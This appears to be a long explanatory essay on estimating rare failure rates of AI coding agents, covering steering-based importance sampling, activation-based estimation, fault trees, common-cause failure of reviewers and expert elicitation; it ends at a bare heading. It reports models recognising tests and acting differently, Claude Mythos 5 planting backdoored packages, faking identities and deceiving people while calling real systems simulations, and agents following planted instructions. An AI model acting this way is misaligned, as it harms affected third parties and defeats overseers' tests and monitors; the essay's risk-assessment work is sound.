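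Angell and colleagues built the altered model using activation steering. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. The researchers took the average activations for a set of unsafe examples, subtracted the average for safe ones, and added the difference to the model's activations while it generated text. This made harmful answers much more common. Steering too hard would produce answers that the original model would almost never give, so they kept the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities. They could also switch back to the original after the first part of an answer. They used an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to choose the combination of settings expected to give the steadiest estimates.

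The method matched ordinary sampling's estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples, a number from which ordinary sampling would probably produce no harmful answers. The method also outperformed ordinary sampling at estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made things up, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behavior.

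These comparisons support the method only down to rates of about one in 10,000. This is because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and Angell and colleagues left out requests where those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are far too low to check by ordinary sampling. For example, they estimate that Microsoft's Phi-4 has a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about belittling people.

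Even an exact estimate for one wording of a request would be of limited use. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. The most dangerous rewording of the same request had an estimated probability of 0.0015, 300 million times higher than the original wording. A rate for the coding agent would therefore have to average over the many ways people might phrase a task, and the worst phrasings could account for most of that average.

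Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the risk of queries they had not examined. If a share *F* of queries have a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for at least one event in *n* deployments. They estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and found that the formula predicted the risk in the other 70% well at different thresholds. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because the new set was only a little over twice the size of the old one, and a random split of rewordings would put versions of nearly every request in both.

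The estimate is reliable only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the coding agent's rare malicious deployments mostly install a compromised package, while the steered agent's mostly add hidden administrator accounts. A batch with no compromised packages would give an estimate that looks precise but omits the main risk. An estimate is suspect if a handful of samples supply most of the total weight, if two differently altered models give different results, or if it is exactly zero. Angell and colleagues estimated zero for one request to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 0.14 for a rewording of it.

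Both the steering and the weights require access to the model's internals, so a developer can use this version of the method, but a firm that rents a closed model usually cannot. The firm can instead change the inputs. For example, if one real task in 10,000 contains instructions planted by an attacker and half the test tasks do, each test task with planted instructions gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the agent deploys malicious code in 5% of those tasks, which is 2.5% of the whole test, they contribute 0.025 × 0.0002, or five in a million, to the real rate. The firm needs other evidence for the one-in-10,000 figure, because the test only measures how often the agent fails when the instructions are present.

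### Estimating from activations

Importance sampling needs an altered version that fails. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. The center, a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on AI safety, worries mainly about a model that behaves well during training because it recognizes that it is being trained, and would behave badly later. People searching for inputs that make such a model behave badly might never find one.

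A neural network computes its output in layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as input. The proposal is to describe the distribution of inputs mathematically, estimate the resulting distribution of activations in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. The last layer belongs to a detector that classifies the output as catastrophic or not, so the final distribution gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. In the essay's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each active for one input in 100. Treating the features as independent gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too low to measure by sampling.

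The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent. If the same inputs activated all 20, the probability would be one in 100. Real features fall somewhere in between, depending partly on which inputs the model receives. A coding agent might have one feature for tasks involving passwords and another for tasks from an unknown sender. How often the two occur together depends on who sends the tasks, and analyzing the model alone cannot determine that.

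Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early versions of these methods on language models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice after a random input, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They obtained the true probabilities by running about four billion inputs. One of their activation-based methods splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines the parts of different activations, which turns 1,000 recorded activations into a million artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts are independent.

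Importance sampling over inputs gave better estimates than the activation-based methods. Both beat ordinary sampling, according to a summary of Hilton's later talk, *Low probability estimation*.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models and questioned how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. Wu and Hilton had used the known answers to adjust each method's estimates before comparing them, which is impossible when the true rate is unknown. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method usually gave overestimates, especially for those tokens.

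Parulekar and Liu's own method, adaptive multilevel splitting, works in stages. It finds the activations closest to producing the target token, generates more like them, keeps the closest of those, and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each of six stages, the probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, although no stage involved anything rarer than one in ten. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of the recombination method, but their errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored better depended on the penalty for underestimating. A heavy penalty favored the recombination method, because most of its errors were overestimates.

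The splitting method replaces the independence assumption with a fitted distribution of activations, and its worst underestimates occurred where that distribution fit the extremes poorly. Parulekar and Liu could trace those errors because they had the brute-force answers. For a real agent, the best available check is to compare the method's estimates with observed rates for events common enough to count. Agreement at one in 1,000 would not guarantee accuracy at one in a billion, but disagreement would clearly indicate failure. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees, and they have not tested the method on larger models.

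The center, by contrast, moved toward simpler networks and stronger results. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced the narrower goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for one kind of network. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a basic neural network, and theirs was untrained, with random weights. Their method tracks averages, correlations and more complex statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

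For networks with four hidden layers, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. With that many samples, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below about one in 5,700. The new method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around one in 570,000, and it remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. This is the best evidence so far that analyzing a network can provide estimates of rates too low to observe by running it. But the method's good guarantees apply only to random networks, and a network's abilities and dangerous behavior come from training. Wu and colleagues suggest handling trained networks by separating the structure that training created from the remaining randomness, but they leave that to future work. For now, nobody can use activation-based estimation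 to estimate how often a commercial agent will fail.

### From single answers to long runs

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps before it deploys anything, and its failure rate can't be estimated just by multiplying the rate for single answers by the number of steps, because the steps aren't independent. Each command the agent runs changes what it sees next. An agent that meets an obstacle may try one workaround after another, and a single bad decision early on can affect everything that follows. If a run had 200 steps and each had the same independent chance of turning the deployment malicious, a rate of 0.0001 per deployment would correspond to about five in 10 million per step.

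Extrapolation carries over to agents most easily, since a task can have an elicitation probability just as a query can, but it requires many runs. Running 1,000 tasks 500 times each takes 500,000 runs, and a task that fails less than about once in 500 runs would probably still show no failures. Testers can't avoid these runs by multiplying token probabilities, because a malicious deployment can come about in countless ways. They could instead score how close each run came to failure, for instance by how far the agent got toward using a credential it had no permission to use. This further assumes that near failures and real failures lie on the same line.

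The experiments closest to agent behavior are again from Jones and colleagues. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant) and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of how many prompts would make the model prefer the bad option were off by a factor of 11 on average. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

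Importance sampling runs into a mathematical problem. Angell and colleagues, who tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering, give a formula for longer exchanges in which the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Products of many uneven numbers are very uneven. Suppose each step's weight follows a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.5, so that a typical weight is within a factor of about 1.6 of the median. The useful fraction of the samples is then roughly

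e^(−σ² × number of steps)

This is 78% after one step but about one in 270,000 after 50 steps, so a million altered 50-step runs would be worth about four. Testers can reduce the problem by altering the model at only one or two important steps, but then they measure only the failures that start at those steps.

The formula also requires simulating the people and systems that respond to the model. For a chatbot this means a user, while for the coding agent it means a code base, tools, colleagues who review changes and possibly an attacker. Errors in simulating any of these would directly affect the estimated rate.

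A hidden weakness spread across several files is also much harder to recognize than a harmful paragraph. Angell and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each answer was harmful, and they note that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system could evade them. As with counting, any failures the judge misses make the estimate too low.

These methods are therefore more useful today for comparing versions of an agent, or for finding the tasks that most need human review, than for supporting an absolute failure rate such as 0.0001 per deployment. If the estimated failure probability on a new version's riskiest tasks is ten times the old version's, the developer has learned something important even if both absolute rates are wrong.

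### Models that suspect a test

All of these estimates describe how a model behaves in tests, and models increasingly recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

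The 96% does not mean that the model was convinced, or that it behaved differently each time. It also comes from alignment evaluations, which may look more artificial than an ordinary coding task. But it is high enough that an assessor has to ask what suspicion does to the measured rate. If *s* is the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, then

measured rate = *s* × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when not suspicious)

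Suppose that the coding agent never fails when it suspects a test and never suspects one in production. If *s* is 96%, the measured failure rate is 1/25 of the real one. The 30,000 clean runs would then count as only 1,200, and the upper bound would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0025. At that rate, the agent would cause 0.6 breaches a year, for an expected annual loss of $600,000.

Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model may be less careful when it believes it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 seemed to believe when it published its malicious package. Suppose an agent deploys malicious code in 1% of the runs it believes are simulations and in 0.01% of the others. If it believes 96% of test runs are simulations, its measured rate will be nearly 1%. If it always recognizes real work, its production rate will be 0.01%, almost 100 times lower. But if it mistakes one real deployment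 in 100 for a simulation, its production rate roughly doubles, to 0.02%.

Neither more testing of the same kind nor more sophisticated statistics reduces this bias. Extrapolation extends a line fitted to the model's behavior when it detects signs of a test. Importance sampling corrects for the changes the tester made to the model, but not for the difference between the test and real work. Activation-based estimates also depend on the input distribution the tester chooses.

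The Alignment Research Center sees a way that estimates of very low probabilities could help detect a model that deliberately behaves well in tests. Such a model will sometimes mistake a test for real use. If it did so once in 10,000 tests and then acted badly, its failure rate in testing would be about 0.0001, while a harmless model's would be close to zero. A method that could measure such small rates could tell the two apart, even without an exact estimate of how often the bad behavior would occur in production. It would still miss a model that acted badly only after a signal that no test contains.

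Testers can also make the model less likely to suspect a test. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. Testers can compare the failure rate in runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with the rate in runs where it doesn't. With 96% of runs mentioning a test, however, only 1,200 of 30,000 runs don't, and the model may have suspected a test in some of those without writing it down.

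## Breaking the event into steps

A failure too rare to observe may still result from a chain of events that are each common enough to study. Malicious code from the coding agent reaches production only if something leads the agent to write it and the review then misses it. If an assessor can estimate the probability of each step, they can calculate the 0.0001 from those estimates, and other people can check the calculation.

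Engineers draw such chains in two directions. An event tree starts with a possible trigger of an accident and branches forward wherever things could go more than one way. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Bell Labs engineers devised fault trees in the early 1960s for a missile launch system. In 1975 the US government's reactor safety study, WASH-1400, used event trees to map how accidents could unfold and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Critics attacked its probabilities, but the study also found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic ones regulators had focused on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island grew out of such minor failures.

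### A tree for the coding agent

Suppose that one deployment in 200 involves a triggering situation, such as a task the agent can't finish within its permissions. In that situation the agent writes malicious code one time in five, and the review misses one in ten of those changes. These values are hypothetical, and they multiply to the assumed rate:

0.005 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The event tree has four possible outcomes:

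| Outcome of a deployment | Probability | Expected number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No triggering situation | 0.995 | 238.8 |
| Trigger, but the agent writes acceptable code | 0.004 | 0.96 |
| Trigger and malicious code, which the review catches | 0.0009 | 0.216 |
| Trigger and malicious code, which the review misses | 0.0001 | 0.024 |

Unlike the 0.0001 figure alone, the tree predicts that the review should catch nine malicious changes for every one that gets through. One firm would see a catch only every four or five years, but a developer with records from 100 such firms should see about 22 catches a year, alongside two or three breaches. If something in the tree is wrong, the developer would therefore find out sooner from the catches than from the breaches.

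A fault tree for the same event starts from the breach and can separate the reasons for it. Malicious code reaches production (0.0001) only if both of these things happen:

- The agent writes malicious code (0.001), for either of two reasons:
  - it can't finish the task within its permissions (0.004) and resorts to malicious code (0.15)
  - an attacker has planted instructions in the task (0.001) and the agent follows them (0.4)
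- The review misses the code (0.1).

The assessor multiplies probabilities when a failure needs several things to happen together, and adds them when any one of several causes is enough. Adding slightly overcounts cases with two causes at once, but this hardly matters when both are rare. Here 0.004 × 0.15 plus 0.001 × 0.4 gives 0.001. The 0.2 in the event tree is therefore an average over two quite different situations. On these numbers, blocking all planted instructions would remove 40% of the risk. Halving the review's miss rate would remove 50%, because the review applies to both causes.

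### Measuring the steps

Apart from the trigger, every factor in the tree is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one event given that others have happened. The 0.2 probability that the agent writes malicious code applies only in triggering situations, so a tester can create those situations and count how often it does so. If it writes malicious code in 30 of 150 such runs, the 95% interval is 14% to 27%. Counting whole deployments instead takes 30,000 runs without a failure to support a rate below 0.0001.

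The firm can also measure the review's miss rate fairly easily by planting malicious changes in the queue. If the reviewers approve ten of 100 planted changes, the interval for the miss rate is 5% to 18%.

The trigger rate is harder to estimate because it depends on real work. In a year of 240 deployments, the firm would expect about one triggering situation, and one observation is compatible with rates from 0.0001 to 0.023. The firm can also search the tickets its programmers handled before the agent arrived, since a task that can't be finished within the rules is the same task for a person or an agent. Ten such tasks among 2,000 would narrow the interval to between 0.0024 and 0.0092. But the firm can only count situations it already recognizes as triggers, and it has no old records of attacks that people invented for AI agents, so for most firms the trigger rate will remain largely a guess.

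### High rates in rare situations

The best public evidence about a factor like the 0.2 comes from Anthropic, which re-created its security incidents in simulation. An automated auditor gave each model a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious artifact such as a package with a backdoor, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In tests of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs. The rates for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 33% and 31%. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight models, at 12%.

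Replacing 0.2 with 0.82 raises the coding agent's rate to 0.00041 per deployment and its expected loss from $24,000 to about $98,000 a year. With 0.31, the loss is about $37,000. Both estimates assume that the trigger occurs in one deployment in 200, but Anthropic does not know how often an impossible task or an unclear authorization arises in real use. If the trigger occurs in one deployment in 20,000, the rate with Mythos 5 drops to about four in a million. The 82% also has a sampling error, with a range of 75% to 88%. Thousands more runs would narrow that range but would not reduce the hundredfold uncertainty in the trigger.

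The 82% is probably too high for ordinary coding work. The auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior, and the list of severe actions covers much more than putting malicious code into production. Every model that took a severe action had also expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people it met were bots or actors.

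An assessor who adds a branch for the model's belief that the systems are not real may be wrong to give it a low probability just because production systems are real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 professed this belief while connected to the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The belief may be partly an excuse for the action, in which case making the belief less plausible would not make the action much less likely.

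Small details of a situation can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found a real company's system and measured how often the model went on to interact with it. The rate was 69% with the original transcript and 67% after the researchers added a domain record showing a long-established business. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A branch defined as "the agent meets an obstacle" is therefore too broad. An operator that tells its agent in writing which systems are off limits may belong in a different branch from one that leaves the agent to infer it.

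Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. Anthropic's internal research model broke off its attack after it recognized a real company, but when Anthropic ran the model repeatedly from that point, the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time. A count of incidents would miss this because it would record one success in one attempt.

### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying the factors is valid as long as each one is conditional on everything before it. The 0.1 therefore has to be the review's miss rate for malicious code that this agent writes in a triggering situation. Most tests of a review instead measure its miss rate for malicious changes that the testers wrote.

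The two rates could differ a lot. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots. A human reviewer may read the agent's explanation of the change and find it convincing. The monitor that would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package failed in this way. If a shared cause raises the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.5, the total becomes

0.005 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005

and the expected loss rises fivefold, to $120,000 a year. Both the agent's own rate and the reviewers' score on the planted changes stay exactly as they were.

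Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. The simplest way to allow for such events is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of a component's failures come from causes that also disable its duplicates.

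Two backup pumps that each fail on one demand in 100 will both fail on one demand in 10,000 if their failures are independent. If β is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, that cause disables both pumps on one demand in 1,000. The probability of losing both is then about 0.0011, about 11 times the independent figure. Adding a third identical pump would cut the independent figure to one in a million, but the shared cause would still disable all three on about one demand in 1,000. More detailed versions of the model estimate separately how often two, three or more components fail together. Engineers fit these models to decades of failure records pooled from many plants, and nobody has comparable records for agents and their reviewers.

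A reviewer is not a duplicate of the agent, but a similar formula works:

miss rate = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*

Here *b* is the share of the agent's malicious changes that a shared weakness hides completely from the reviewer, and *m* is the reviewer's miss rate for the rest. If *m* is 0.1, a *b* of 0.44 gives the 0.5 above.

Applying the same formula to Gooen's worked example changes the estimated value of its safeguard. The Delegation Risk Framework adds a verifier to the code deployer that catches 99% of malicious deployments, which lowers the expected loss from $100 to $1. Suppose the verifier cannot detect 10% of real malicious deployments, such as code that leaks passwords through ordinary log files, and the 99% figure comes from tests that included none of these. The miss rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.109, and the expected loss is about $11. Raising the catch rate on the other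 cases from 99% to 99.9% would save 81 cents, while halving the share the verifier cannot detect would save almost $5.

Gooen describes the verifier as formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof shows the program does what its specification requires. The proof rules out programming errors in the verifier, but it doesn't help with a type of malicious code that the specification fails to describe.

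Shared causes also limit how much a firm gains from adding AI reviewers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a mathematical model of many agents built on one foundation model. It finds that sharing the foundation model creates a minimum level of extreme risk that remains however many agents there are. This matches the case of the third pump. The parameters are illustrative, so the result describes the structure of the problem and doesn't estimate the size of the risk. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of malicious changes, and half of those misses come from a shared weakness, both will miss about 5% of the changes, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

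A well-designed review can reduce the overlap. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for a coding agent at a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp. In their design, reviewers first judge a change without seeing the agent's explanation of it. Automated checks run where the agent cannot alter them, and a checking tool that the agent helped write does not count as independent. They admit that their argument fails if the safeguards share a weakness, and that several tools that miss the same problems catch no more than one tool would.

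To test for the overlap, the tester saves the malicious changes that the agent wrote in the re-created triggering situations and sends those to the reviewers, instead of changes that people made up. If the reviewers miss 15 of 30 such changes, the miss rate is 50%, with an interval of 31% to 69%, so even this small sample would rule out a miss rate of 10%.

### Estimates and allowances

Two trees can look identical although their numbers mean different things. In one, the assessor estimates a number for each step and calculates the total. In the other, somebody decides what total is acceptable and divides it among the branches.

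In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the nonprofit SaferAI presents nine cyberattack models that estimate each part of the risk separately and then combine the estimates into a total. The models cover people who attack with the help of AI, not agents that misbehave, but the method also applies to agents. The frequency of attacks is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year. The probability of success is estimated from the steps of an attack, counting only those whose failure would stop it. Multiplying the frequency, the probability of success and the harm per success gives the expected harm per year. For example, if ten groups each made 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $100,000 of damage per success, the expected damage would be $1 million a year.

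For each factor, SaferAI relies mostly on expert judgment to estimate a value without AI and then how a model of a given ability would change it. This can show where defenses matter. In one ransomware scenario, gaining higher privileges on a machine was harder than moving to other machines for attackers without AI, but easier for attackers using the best AI agents of late 2025.

SaferAI acknowledges that it has not yet validated its models against real incidents and that they treat the factors as independent. The independence assumption is doubtful here too. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the formula doubles the damage. But easier success also attracts more attackers, and if the number of attempts doubles as well, the damage quadruples.

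In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from a limit on the total risk. Over three months, the agent must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, which they define as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They assign half of this limit, 1 in 20,000, to harm involving human malice and half to everything else. They divide the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, where the agent secretly pursues an aim of its own, so the limit for each is 1 in 40,000.

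None of these figures is evidence about the agent. Barrett and colleagues note that the limit has no derivation, and most of the evidence for meeting it is still "to be gathered". They also changed the decision the case supports, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for further work on the safeguards. The division is also unfinished. Scheming could do harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on company systems, but the claim about the robots' code already uses the full 1 in 40,000, leaving nothing for the direct actions.

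An allowance is useful because it can be turned into a testable requirement. Suppose the firm with the coding agent also wanted less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach in three months. The agent makes 60 deployments in that time, so the limit per deployment is 1 in 600,000. If the agent writes malicious code in one deployment in 1,000, the review may miss at most one malicious change in 600. By the rule of three, to show this, the review would have to catch all of 1,800 realistic malicious changes in a test. The firm might reasonably decide to restrict the agent's permissions instead.

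The danger is that someone will later treat the allowance as an estimate. Multiplying 1 in 40,000 by $10 million gives $250, which looks like an expected loss but contains no information about what the agent does. Similarly, the Delegation Risk Framework multiplies a nuclear target of one core damage event per million reactor-years by $10 billion of damage to get $10,000 a year, then calls the research assistant's $8,000 a year "roughly comparable". The $10,000 is based on a target and the $8,000 on made-up probabilities. The US regulator's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 reactor-years, which would make the nuclear figure $1 million a year.

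Gooen's probability of 0.0001 for malicious code matches a step on the guideline scale in the Delegation Risk Framework's calculator. The scale goes down by factors of ten from 0.1, which is labeled "common without mitigation". The 0.0001 is neither an estimate from evidence nor an allowance, because choosing a step on such a scale mostly means turning a word like "common" into a number.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has the structure of a calculation but keeps the adjectives. One part covers catastrophic harm from misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that its developer and a reasonable observer would reject. The report separates misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from two unknown forms, one that would show up across many situations and one that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it breaks the expected harm into three factors:

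probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then argues for ratings in words. For example, it calls severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the resulting catastrophe. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the factoring is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the factors.

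Verbal ratings such as "low" avoid false precision when there is little data, but they can't be multiplied. Two factors rated "low" give a combined probability of one in 100 if "low" means one in ten, but one in a million if it means one in 1,000. Readers who agree on every rating could therefore still differ 10,000-fold on the overall probability.

The factors also depend on one another. Anthropic claims that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. As thezvi notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of past incidents would be less reassuring and the safeguards would be less effective, so two factors would rise together. Anthropic's separate claims imply that the covered risk is "very low", but it rates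 the risk as "low" because its reasoning is uncertain.

### Branches nobody drew

Calculation can't reveal a branch that the assessor left out. The probabilities of the four outcomes in the coding agent's event tree would add up to one even if dangers were left out, because an overlooked danger falls within a branch treated as harmless. In this tree, that is mostly the 99.5% of deployments without a triggering situation. If one in 10,000 of those deployments includes a compromised public package that also gets past review, the true rate is double the calculated one. The tree also assumes that all code goes through review. If an agent found an old password and used it to deploy directly, its code would skip review and the 0.1 for that step would not apply.

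Gooen's example contains an omission of this kind. After adding the verifier, whose stated job is to catch malicious deployments, the Delegation Risk Framework gives a total of $671 for the whole research assistant. That total includes $1 for malicious code but nothing for buggy code, which accounted for $1,000 before the verifier was added. Restoring the missing $1,000 raises the total to $1,671 and reduces the margin under the $2,000 budget from $1,329 to $329.

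According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, fault trees suit systems that engineers can divide into parts with known failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide that way, and an AI system can fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper's method is to look for missing branches by reviewing the system's capabilities, knowledge and access.

Even a careful list of pathways to catastrophe tends to reflect what its makers already worried about. In its report, Anthropic lists eight, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or sabotaging safety research, and argues that they are sufficient. thezvi disagrees, because the pathways mostly involve a model that intends harm, whereas much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to the agents' goals. thezvi adds that having an answer to eight dangers one has thought of is little evidence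 of having an answer to a ninth, because the eight are not a fair sample.

Comparing the list with one from another field is an easy way to find gaps. Barrett and colleagues checked the RobotCorp case against British government guidance on insider threats, which deals with employees who harm their own organization. They found that they had not considered an agent that influences employees, makes a malicious employee more capable, or helps an outsider reach the company's systems. Such cases are hard to place in a tree that first separates events involving human malice from those that don't. Barrett and colleagues put a mixed case in the branch for its dominant cause, but they have not yet tried this rule on cases such as an agent persuading an employee to switch off a check.

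## Asking experts for a number

For factors that are hard to measure, such as the trigger rate in the coding agent's event tree, assessors can use expert elicitation. They ask several experts the same precisely worded questions, collect probabilities or ranges under rules meant to limit known errors, and record the experts' reasons along with the numbers. Nuclear engineers have long used this method to estimate quantities for which no plant had records. The result is still an opinion, and for very rare events the wording of the question can change the answer by several orders of magnitude.

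### An elicitation step by step

Suppose the firm asks five security engineers how often one of the agent's deployments will put malicious code into production. It first gives them the exact definition of the event.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an extreme example of a well-defined event from US terrorism insurance. Insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, given the weight of explosive, the amount of radioactive cesium and the wind direction. That much detail is suitable for estimating damage but not probability, because the chance of exactly that bomb is almost zero, and vivid details can make a story seem more likely even though each one makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write the scenarios and an independent team of insurance underwriters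 to assign the probabilities and losses, so that nobody has to judge the likelihood of a story they invented.

The engineers then read the same evidence, such as test results, the review's record and reports of similar incidents. The firm leaves out its own estimate of 0.0001 because people's answers tend to move toward a number they have just seen.

Each engineer gives a 90% range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, before giving a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to build a narrow range around it. Even when people give the range first, the truth usually falls outside their 90% ranges much more than 10% of the time.

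The firm must also say whether "best guess" means the median or the mean, since the expected loss depends on the mean. Goldstein and Rothschild avoided this ambiguity in *Lay understanding of probability distributions* by having people build a whole distribution on a screen and calculating the statistics from it. This was more accurate than asking for each statistic directly.

The firm also tests the engineers on questions whose answers it already knows. The engineers then compare their reasons and revise their answers privately, and the firm combines the results. SaferAI used a similar procedure for one of its cyberattack scenarios, with nine cybersecurity experts and two rounds of estimates. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion between rounds. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for that one scenario.

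### Weighting experts by their record

Around 1990, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on the test questions. The questions should come from the same field, and the experts must not know the answers. For the coding agent, one question could be how many of last year's 2,000 changes the reviewers sent back for security reasons.

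Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, and the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Here are two hypothetical experts after ten questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th to 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
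| 50th to 95th | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.002 |

To get the calibration score, Cooke first measures the mismatch:

2*N* × Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in a range, and *p* is the share that should have fallen there. The mismatch is 1.5 for expert A and 15 for expert B. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least that large by chance. Cooke approximates this probability with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert B is badly overconfident, since six of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges when only one should have.

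A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well by always giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration usually affects the weights more, because calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few.

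Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using 80% of each study's test questions to set the performance weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Their answers were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but somewhat less well calibrated. An earlier check by Robert Clemen on fewer studies found no clear advantage.

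This is reasonable evidence for weighting experts' estimates of ordinary quantities, but weaker evidence for weighting their estimates of a rate as low as 0.0001. The firm knows the answers to its test questions because they concern events common enough to count. An engineer who judges 10% rates well may be unable to tell a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million.

### Discussion and Delphi

In the Delphi method, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and answer again. Anonymity keeps a senior or confident person from dominating. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described an early trial in 1963, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether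 the true number was in the narrower range. Experts may converge because they have learned from one another, or because they don't want to be outliers.

Sometimes experts don't converge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) report in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that they had expected debate to bring the participants together. On the most divisive questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start. If the five engineers still disagree widely after a discussion, the firm should report that instead of pressing them to agree.

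### Two averages, a factor of 22 apart

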